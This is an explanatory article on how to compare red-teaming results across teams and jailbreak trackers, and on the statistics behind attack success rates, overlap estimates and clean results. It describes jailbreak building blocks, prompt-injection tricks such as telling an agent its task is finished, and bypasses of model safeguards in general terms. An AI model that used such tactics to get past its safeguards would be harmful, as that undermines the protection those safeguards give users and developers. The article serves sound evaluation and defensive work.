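Researchers could use AI agents to run an inexpensive trial of a study comparing independent teams. Cui and Alexander gave six language models the same data-analysis task, for a total of 480 attempts. Even runs with identical settings produced different estimates, which fell into clusters, apparently because of choices such as how to treat missing values. But repeated runs of one model are more like one team repeating its work than like many independent teams.

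A study of a commercial model would need the developer's help to freeze the safeguards, although an open model would avoid that problem. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* noted in 2022 that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong reasons not to share what they find. Some outside testers also have less time than before, telling Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. SecureBio, for example, received access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

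### Joint tests by governments and companies

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, has run several joint testing exercises, which are the closest that separate teams have come to working from a shared brief. The first, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability, so it wasn't red teaming. A second exercise, published in 2025, was closer to red teaming. The institutes used prompts translated from a common set to test two open models in ten languages on several kinds of harm, including jailbreaks. They found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still needed to check the automated judge.

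The institutes shared models and prompts but divided the languages among themselves. A gap between the French and Korean results could therefore come from the model, the translation or the raters. At least two teams would have to test each language independently to separate these causes.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings in August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the other and used its own internal tests. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI found the Claude models less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In Anthropic's simulations, o3 also did well, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

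Both companies reported good results for o3, which is some evidence that its safety didn't depend on OpenAI's choice of test. This is weaker evidence about any particular rate, because the two companies had different goals, attacks and judges. If they had disagreed about o3, nobody could have told which of these differences was responsible.

Developers sometimes have more than one outside team evaluate a new model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a nonprofit. Two such teams can cover more ground than one by studying different questions, but they check each other's results only where their questions overlap.

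### Same order, different level

Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from comparing two sets of attacks within one organisation. The nonprofit FAR.AI, which publishes the *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as personas and text encodings. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. One experienced red-teamer then built another 500 from the same blocks. FAR.AI tested both sets on the same models, with the same goals and judge. It calls a jailbreak *universal* if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biology or cybersecurity.

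| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI says the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The expert set was half the size, so the advantage is larger as a share of attacks, at about 12 times for Grok 4.5 and 26 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models still ranked in the same order on both sets.

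A *rank correlation* measures this kind of agreement. Suppose two teams rank five models from safest to most vulnerable. Team 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and Team 2 ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's version takes the difference d between the two ranks of each model and uses this formula, where n is the number of models and there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Four models differ by one place, so the sum of d² is 4, and ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical orders, and −1 means opposite ones. ρ depends only on rank, so it would still be 0.8 if Team 2's success rates were all twice as high. For the same reason, swapping two neighbouring models has the same effect on ρ whether their success rates are nearly equal or far apart. High values are more likely to occur by chance when there are few models. Two random orders of three models match perfectly one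 time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five models.

FAR.AI reports a correlation (ρ) of 0.93 between the average success rates of its random and expert attacks. It concludes that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found, rather than finding new kinds of weakness. However, the correlation is based on ten combinations of model and domain from only two models, Grok and Gemini. It is therefore better evidence of which domains are weak than of how a larger set of models would rank. The expert also had to use the same building blocks as the software. Results from a team with its own methods might agree less, as happened when two versions of Shade ranked Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in opposite orders.

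### Why trackers report different quantities

Public leaderboards, or trackers, let readers compare organisations that work more independently. But their headline figures measure different things:

| Tracker | Headline measure | What raises a model's standing |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, misuse benchmarks | Chance of a break within one attempt | Fewer attempts succeed |
| FAR.AI | Expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak | Reusable attacks are rarer or dearer to find |
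| Artificial Analysis | Weighted mean of refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | More correct refusals, or fewer needless ones |

Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. Including them can change how models rank. Suppose Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 94% and answers 95%. If the harmful-request score counts twice as much as the harmless-request score, A averages 89 and B averages 94. A tracker that counted only harmful requests would rank A higher, even though both trackers had measured the models correctly.

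FAR.AI's costs need more explanation. The security company Irregular, in *When Success Rates Mislead*, sets out the basic relation:

Expected cost per success = cost of one try ÷ probability that it succeeds

One of its examples measures a model's hacking ability rather than its safeguards. Each run costs $40.18 and 4.16% of runs succeed, so the expected cost per success is about $965.

FAR.AI counts a "try" as one new combination of building blocks, tested on enough goals to see whether it is universal. At the rates in the table above, random search would need an average of about 16 combinations to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI puts the costs at $58 and $278, after correcting for redundant jailbreaks. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a lower limit of about $14,000.

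According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), these dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would pay for it. They depend on query prices, so if two models had identical safeguards, one that cost twice as much to query would look harder to break. Other ways of estimating the costs changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

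These costs and Gray Swan's percentages can't be converted into each other. On Gray Swan's tracker, attacks seeking help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt. Those breaks could come from one attack that works on many goals, or from many attacks that each work on one. FAR.AI would count a universal jailbreak only in the first case. The two trackers can still rank models in the same order if they test the same versions.

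### Four models on two trackers

Two security companies, F5 and Snyk, have published results for model versions that FAR.AI also tested. F5 scores each model on its resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, and a higher score is safer. Snyk's score runs from 0 to 1,000, and a lower score is safer (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, *How We Evaluate Model Risk*). Snyk runs each model as an agent and attacks it adaptively.

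| Model | FAR.AI, June and July 2026 | Other tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak found | F5, August: first on the board |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for a universal jailbreak | F5, August: last on the board |
| Grok 4.3 | Universal jailbreaks found | F5, July: 16.25, lowest of the latest flagship models |
| GPT-5.5 | No universal jailbreak found | Snyk, August: 92, second lowest of five OpenAI models |

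F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranks Fable 5 safest and Grok 4.5 least safe, which agrees with FAR.AI's findings. F5 Labs (2026) also agrees with FAR.AI about Grok 4.3, which scored 16.25 in July, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced this pattern. However, the teams agree only about the extremes. FAR.AI found nothing for Fable 5 or three other models, so its results can't confirm that Fable 5 is the safest.

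The trackers may also agree partly because their attacks come from similar sources. FAR.AI took most of its building blocks from published papers, code repositories and forums, and F5 also tests common attacks. A model trained to resist well-known jailbreaks would do well on both boards but might still be vulnerable to a new one. There are also business links, since Gray Swan is among the partners that supported the risk taxonomy Artificial Analysis launched with its index. This doesn't mean that the two share test questions, but their agreement would be more convincing if they were unconnected.

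We can conclude very little from the GPT-5.5 row. Both results are favourable to the model, but neither confirms the other's ranking, because Snyk compared it only with other OpenAI models in that snapshot and FAR.AI compared it with models from other companies.

A shared test name, like a shared model name, doesn't guarantee that two teams' results are comparable. Mazeika and colleagues combined HarmBench's requests with 16 attack methods and judged the responses with their own classifier. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard uses the requests without any attack and judges the responses with a different classifier, so two "HarmBench scores" for one model may have only the requests in common.

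### Tracing a disagreement

Amazon's researchers and FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with different safeguards and different standards for success, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. Amazon's researchers bypassed the model's safeguards in June 2026, and Anthropic added a filter in response. FAR.AI tested the model with that filter in the week of July 13 and found no universal jailbreak. Amazon showed that a bypass existed, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that worked on more than three quarters of a domain.

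Parties who reviewed Amazon's evidence together could still disagree about its importance. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. The bypass was real, but by Anthropic's account it gave an attacker little that other models wouldn't.

Differences in effort explain another apparent conflict. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, although some jailbreaks took ten minutes and others seven hours. FAR.AI found nothing on several later models. It fixed its attacks in advance and deliberately left out those that adapt to the target's responses, which it says can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The two also define a universal jailbreak differently. Davies uses the term for one that lets a user complete a harmful process requiring many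 exchanges with the model. A model could therefore pass FAR.AI's test even if the institute's testers could break it with a day's work.

Safeguard settings can reverse a red-teaming result even when the underlying model is the same. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model's parameters). One early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while the variants with full production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Two teams testing "GPT-6.2 Astra" in the same fortnight could therefore have correctly reported opposite findings.

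A judge's errors can matter more when a tracker applies a threshold. In FAR.AI's validation sample, the judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. If those rates applied equally to every attack, one that worked on 95% of goals would score only about 73% and wouldn't count as universal. In biology, the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. The errors must be less even than that, because FAR.AI counted ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, its count of zero in biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than a zero in cybersecurity would be, because the judge missed only 11.4% of real jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A team with a more sensitive judge could report many more universal jailbreaks from the same responses.

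### Estimating the failures nobody found

When teams deliver lists of failures, the simplest measure for comparing them is *overlap*, the number of failures that both teams found divided by the number that at least one found. Rates and ranks don't help much with such lists. Suppose one team finds 30 distinct failures and another finds 24, with 12 in common. Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so the overlap is 12 ÷ 42, or 29%.

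A low overlap between two teams' findings suggests that more failures remain, but it doesn't mean that either team did poor work. If each team finds a random half of all the failures, they will share a quarter of the total and miss another quarter, so the overlap will be one third of the failures found.

*Capture-recapture* turns this into an estimate. Biologists use the method to count animals: they catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Here the first team's 30 failures are the marked ones. The second team found 12 of them, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures, its 24 must be 40% of the total:

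Estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

That leaves 18 failures that neither team found. The estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Both assumptions are usually false for red teams, which makes the estimate too low.

Suppose the model actually has 100 failures, but 40 of them appear only when the attacker uses images, and both teams use only text. If the teams search independently among the other 60, and one finds 50% of them and the other 40%, they will have 30 and 24 failures, with about 12 in common. The estimate is again 60, which is correct for text attacks but can't include failures that neither team's methods could reach.

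Uneven difficulty has a similar effect even when both teams could find everything, because obvious failures inflate the overlap and make the search look more complete than it is. For example, there might be nine obvious failures that both teams find and 105 obscure ones, of which one team finds 21 and the other finds 15. By chance, they will have about 21 × 15 ÷ 105 = 3 of the obscure failures in common. The lists again have 30 and 24 entries with 12 shared, but the true total is 114, nearly twice the estimate.

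*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier exercises, found that crowdsourced testers with limited time typically concentrated on areas where attacks succeeded easily, and could leave areas that were more complex to attack completely untested. Two such groups would find many of the same failures, and an organiser who took that overlap as a sign that most failures had been found might stop testing too soon.

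If the teams divide the work, the opposite error occurs and the estimate is too high. If one team attacks mainly through text and the other mainly through images, they might share only three failures, and the formula would give 30 × 24 ÷ 3 = 240. If they share none, it gives no estimate. An organiser who wants to use capture-recapture should let the teams' work overlap without coordinating it, and should normally treat the result as a lower limit if the teams use similar methods.

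### When two findings count as one

All these figures depend on which failures the teams count as the same. In the example with 30 and 24 findings, only six might match under a strict rule, for an estimated total of 120, while 18 might match under a loose rule, for a total of 40. A loose rule would also merge some findings within each team's list, which would lower the 30 and the 24.

Software vulnerabilities have fairly clear boundaries. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether AI models could rediscover six known bugs. A reviewer counted a match only if the model identified the bug's location, its cause, the input an attacker could use to trigger it, and a plausible effect. Two of the bugs were in the same file, so a model could look for one and report the other. The benchmark recorded that as a real bug but not as a match for the task. Its automatic grader relied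 on keyword matching, which couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so the main results didn't use it.

GPT-5.5 identified the target in five of 18 attempts, but those five covered only three of the six bugs.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can't be traced to a specific line of code. Two attacks can have the same wording, use the same trick in different words, or exploit the same weakness with different tricks. Counting by wording produces too many findings, because an attack with a changed name or amount of money counts as a new finding. Counting by weakness is more useful to the developer, who wants to know how many things to fix, but it requires a theory of why each attack works.

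Teams can check whether two findings share a cause by fixing the cause of the first and trying the second again. If the second attack still works, the fix didn't cover it, and it deserves a separate entry. If it stops working, the two may share a cause, but a broad filter could also have blocked two unrelated attacks.

### One trick in thousands of attacks

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a large count of findings can be (reported by Zorz in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, November 2026). It compares two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for each success. Both tools attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on the same 560 tasks.

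| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks broken at least once | 385 (69%) | 187 (33%) |
| Working attacks per broken task | 19 | 23 |

PISmith is the stronger red team by either of the first two measures. He et al. then used each collection to train models to resist prompt injection, and tested those models with three kinds of attack the models had not seen. If PISmith had found more distinct weaknesses, its collection should have produced the safer models. The next table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own actions, while in supervised training it learns to copy recorded correct actions.

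| Model and training | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 | 6 |

Zorz reported that PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, though. The others are differences of only one or two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Zorz also notes that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates apply to known weak spots rather than ordinary use. The results show that a larger collection doesn't necessarily produce a safer model, but they don't establish that it usually produces a worse one.

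He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

To compare the attacks by strategy instead of wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for similar meanings, and used an algorithm to reduce them to a small set of basic strategies, which a single attack could combine. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully the known strategies explained a new attack. A reworded version of a known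 attack should score near 1, and an attack with a new strategy near 0.

Two teams could compare their lists using the same procedure, by checking how well one team's strategies explain the other's attacks. The result would depend on the models that write the descriptions and give the ratings, so people would need to check a sample.

The researchers measured how well the growing collections of attacks from PISmith and RL-Hammer explained a separate set of attacks that imitate chat-template markers. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stalled or fell after the first two of nine stages. A third tool, designed by He and colleagues to reward new strategies, reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

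This supports the suspicion of repetition only indirectly. The score measures coverage of one family of attacks, so a collection with many strategies of other kinds could still score poorly. PISmith's decline is also odd, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove the strategies already in it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may have crowded rarer ones out of the algorithm's summary. The score therefore depends on how often a strategy appears as well as whether it appears, and it doesn't show how many distinct strategies the 7,132 attacks contain.

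## Calculating the uncertainty of a rate, a difference and a zero

A team that attacks 150 goals once each and succeeds on 75 has measured an ASR of 50%, but another 150 goals of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The *standard error* (SE) is the typical size of that chance variation. For n independent goals with one attempt each:

SE = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 150) = 0.041

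A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, here from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues use an exact method and get almost the same range, 41.7% to 58.3%.

They warn that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because models' responses vary randomly and future requests may differ from those in the test. The interval does cover the randomness of the responses, as the next calculation shows. But it doesn't account for any mismatch with future requests, similarities between goals, the judge's errors or differences between teams.

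### Intervals for small tests

The simple method works badly with few goals or a rate near zero. If an attack succeeds on two goals out of 50, the method gives an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%, even though a success rate can't be negative. With no successes, the interval has no width, as if the team were certain that the true rate is zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, whose centre is close to the rate a team would get after adding two successes and two failures to its data. For two successes in 50 goals, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%.

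### More goals or more attempts

A team with time for more testing can add goals or make more attempts at the ones it has. Each goal has its own probability of success, p. The average of K attempts at one goal varies around that p with variance p(1 − p) ÷ K. The value of p also varies from goal to goal, with variance Var(p). These two variances add up, and averaging over n independent goals divides the total by n:

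Variance of the rate by attempts = Var(p) ÷ n + E[p(1 − p)] ÷ (n × K)

E[ ] means the average over all goals, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for tests of language models in general.

Suppose the average p is 0.2, Var(p) is 0.06 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.10. With one attempt per goal the two parts add up to 0.16, which equals 0.2 × 0.8, the figure in the simple formula. That is why the simple interval already covers random responses. Other designs give these standard errors:

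| Design | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 goals, one attempt each | 100 | 0.040 |
| 100 goals, ten attempts each | 1,000 | 0.026 |
| 100 goals, unlimited attempts | unlimited | 0.024 |
| 400 goals, one attempt each | 400 | 0.020 |

Trying 400 goals once each gives a more precise rate than trying 100 goals any number of times, because extra attempts at the same goal shrink only the second part of the formula. Repeated attempts still make sense when good goals are scarce or take a lot of work to write.

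The formula applies to the rate by attempts. ASR at K has one result per goal, however many attempts are made, so a team that makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals has 100 results and can use the simple formula or the Wilson interval. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that changing K changes the quantity being estimated, so raising K doesn't make an existing estimate more precise.

Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the second part without extra attempts. Miller advises against it unless the goal is to measure the model at temperature zero. In one of Miller's examples, the questions have true or false answers and the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. In a second example, setting the temperature to zero also changes the average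 score.

### The same goals or new ones

The right standard error also depends on whether a claim concerns only the goals in the test or all goals like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, call accuracy in the first case *benchmark accuracy* and in the second *generalized accuracy*. For a claim about only the goals in the test, only the second part of the variance formula applies. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work.

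This distinction determines how closely a second test should match the first. With 100 goals, one attempt each and the figures above, two runs on the same list should differ by less than about 9 percentage points in 95% of cases. If the second team draws 100 new goals from the same population, the margin grows to about 11 points. A team that applies the 9-point margin to a test with new goals will therefore report too many failures to replicate.

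### What more goals can't remove

Teams also differ in skill, methods and judges. Suppose that, because of such differences, the rates that teams would get with unlimited goals have a standard deviation of 0.08. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one in a controlled study. If T teams each test their own n goals, the variance of their average gains a third part:

Variance = 0.08² ÷ T + Var(p) ÷ (n × T) + E[p(1 − p)] ÷ (n × K × T)

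The next table divides the same 400 goals, tried once each, among different numbers of teams.

| Teams | Goals per team | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.032 |

Even if one team tested a million goals, its standard error would still be 0.08. The between-team part matters only for claims about what competent teams in general would find, so a team describing only its own procedure can leave it out.

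A team that leaves variation between teams out of a general claim gets more overconfident as it collects more data. With 100 goals, a single team's ordinary 95% interval would contain the average rate across all teams only about 62% of the time. This falls to 37% with 400 goals and 8% with 10,000, because the interval narrows around that team's own result.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern with judges and prompts. Messing had three judge models assess 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score, and their disagreements over particular responses added 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt contributed under 0.5%. In this test and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of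 judge and prompt were 53% to 70% too small. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%. Using five prompts and repeating every judgement eight times would take 13 times as many judgements and cut it by only another 5%.

The equivalent problem for AI agents is the *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks of agents' abilities. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Rankings of specific model-scaffold combinations had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of models across scaffolds had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. Many of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and adding any number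 of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

These studies measured judges and scaffolds, so they don't show how much results vary between red teams. Estimating that variation takes more than a handful of teams. If the results of four teams had a standard deviation of 0.08, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.05 to 0.30.

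### Related goals and repeated attempts

All these formulas assume that the goals are independent. Translations of one request, or several requests built from one template, tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than a new goal would. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. If clusters have m members on average, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

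Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Repeated attempts at one goal also form a cluster. In the example with 100 goals and ten attempts each, ρ is 0.06 ÷ 0.16 = 0.375 and the design effect is about 4.4. The 1,000 attempts therefore give as much information as about 229 independent ones. A team that put n = 1,000 into the simple formula would report a standard error of 0.013, half the correct 0.026.

*Clustered standard errors* make this correction from the data, by adding up how strongly results in each cluster vary together. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, it was almost twice as large. Clustered standard errors are suitable when a red team has many clusters and wants the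 error of an average. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests even clustered intervals were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage.

The *bootstrap* is useful when there is no convenient formula for the uncertainty, as with the ratio of two success rates or a model's place in a ranking. The team draws 100 goals at random from its own 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the result, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It has to draw whole goals, with all their attempts, because drawing single attempts would treat attempts at the same goal as independent. Where goals come in families, it should draw whole families. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of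 individual paraphrases for this reason.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, and Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow in small tests. It also fails when no attack succeeds, because every new list drawn from 100 failures contains only failures, so the interval has zero width.

A *mixed model* estimates several sources of variation at once, such as goals, judges and teams, and can be used even when some teams skipped some goals. NIST reports that mixed models often give more precise estimates than simple averages but require more assumptions about the data. They are worth using when a team wants to know where the variation comes from, but each source needs enough examples, and the five templates in the study of attackers' instructions were too few.

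Leaving out a source of variation can also mislead. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, first fitted a mixed model with a term for each question's subject but none for the question itself. The standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a question term reduced it to 0.0130, because the analysis could then account for every model having answered the same questions.

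### Comparing two models on the same goals

When two models face the same goals, a *paired* analysis compares them goal by goal. Suppose an attack makes one attempt at each of 100 goals and succeeds on 30 against Model A and 20 against Model B:

| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against A | 15 | 15 |
| Fails against A | 5 | 65 |

Treating the two rates as if they came from separate lists of goals gives:

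SE of the difference = √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.061

The interval for the 10-point difference then runs from −2 to 22 points, so the models might be equally vulnerable. The paired analysis scores each goal as 1 if the attack succeeds only against A, −1 if it succeeds only against B, and 0 otherwise. These scores average 0.10, with a variance of 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19:

Paired SE = √(0.19 ÷ 100) = 0.044

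Pairing narrows the interval to between 1.5 and 18.5 points, so it now excludes zero. Many goals are easy for both models to resist or hard for both, and pairing cancels out this shared difficulty.

*McNemar's test* uses only the 20 goals on which the results differ. If the models were equally vulnerable, the attack on each of those goals would be equally likely to have succeeded against either model, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur 4.1% of the time. The test also works for two attacks on one model. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses it to compare a prompt-injection attack called AutoInject with the best of several fixed templates on four models.

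A difference that barely passes such a test may easily fail it the next time. If A really is 10 points more vulnerable, a second team with 100 new goals would have only about a 63% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero. Suppose it finds a difference of 6 points, plus or minus 8.5. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the gap between 10 and 6 is well within what chance could produce. The second team should compare the sizes of the two differences rather than whether each one passed the test.

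It can avoid the problem by calculating the number of goals beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% threshold, Miller's formula simplifies to:

n = 7.84 × variance of the paired scores ÷ d²

With a variance of 0.19, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 150 goals, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 600. Many red-teaming papers use 50 or 100.

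Extra attempts per goal help more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate, because pairing already removes much of the variation between goals, so chance in the responses makes up more of what remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions. At 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach significance, and a paired one needs 8. Pairing and averaging many answers to each question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

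Wang found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more uncertainty to a paired difference than the choice of questions does, but the data came only from tests whose questions have correct answers. Models with different safety training may be vulnerable to different attack goals. If so, pairing would remove less of the variation, and extra attempts would help less.

### Comparing many models

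Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests, and each test at the 5% threshold can produce a false alarm. If the tests were independent and all the models equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The tests aren't independent because each model appears in three pairs, and Mandujano Reyes found at least one false alarm 19% of the time in a simulation.

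The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If Models A and B were two of four models that the team had compared in every combination, there would be six comparisons, and the threshold would fall to 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083, or 0.83%. The 4.1% result for Models A and B would then no longer count as significant.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and a looser one to each weaker result in turn. *Learning to Inject* reports probabilities below 0.0001 for three of its four models and 0.031 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0125, the Claude result would not count as significant. With Holm's method it would, because the other three results pass first and the threshold for the last is 0.05.

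Mandujano Reyes also compared six open models on 1,497 exam questions. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three was not significant under the mixed model, where its p-value of 0.0034 was just above the 0.0033 threshold, so two sound methods can give different results for a borderline ranking.

Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, but finding a difference doesn't establish how they all rank. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight attacker models and found overwhelming evidence that their success rates weren't all equal. But Phi-3.5-MoE succeeded more often than Qwen2-72B against one target (7.5% to 6.7%) and less often against the other (6.7% to 7.3%), with widely overlapping intervals both times.

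Software for these calculations is available. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles clustered, paired and multiple comparisons with methods that are all decades old.

### When no attack succeeds

If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a team can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

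(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. No successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the limit is 0.57% for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench.

Teams can publish different upper limits for the same result of zero successes. *Learning to Inject* reports that two fixed attacks never succeeded in 144 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gives a Wilson upper limit of 2.60%. The rule of three gives 2.1%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Two such limits are directly comparable only if the same method produced both. Either limit here is too low if the judge missed successful attacks.

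FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of building blocks on Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. The rule fits this test well because software drew each combination separately. Up to about 0.3% of such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. This limit applies only to random combinations of those building blocks, not to attacks that a skilled attacker would devise.

### How much evidence a clean result contains

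Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's belief that a model is unsafe. The answer depends on two probabilities: q₁, the chance that the testing procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After n independent runs without a success, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by:

Likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))^n

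Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then one ninth as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe (0.1 ÷ 0.9). If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, one failure lowers the chance that it is unsafe to 10%, and a second independent failure lowers it to about 1.2%.

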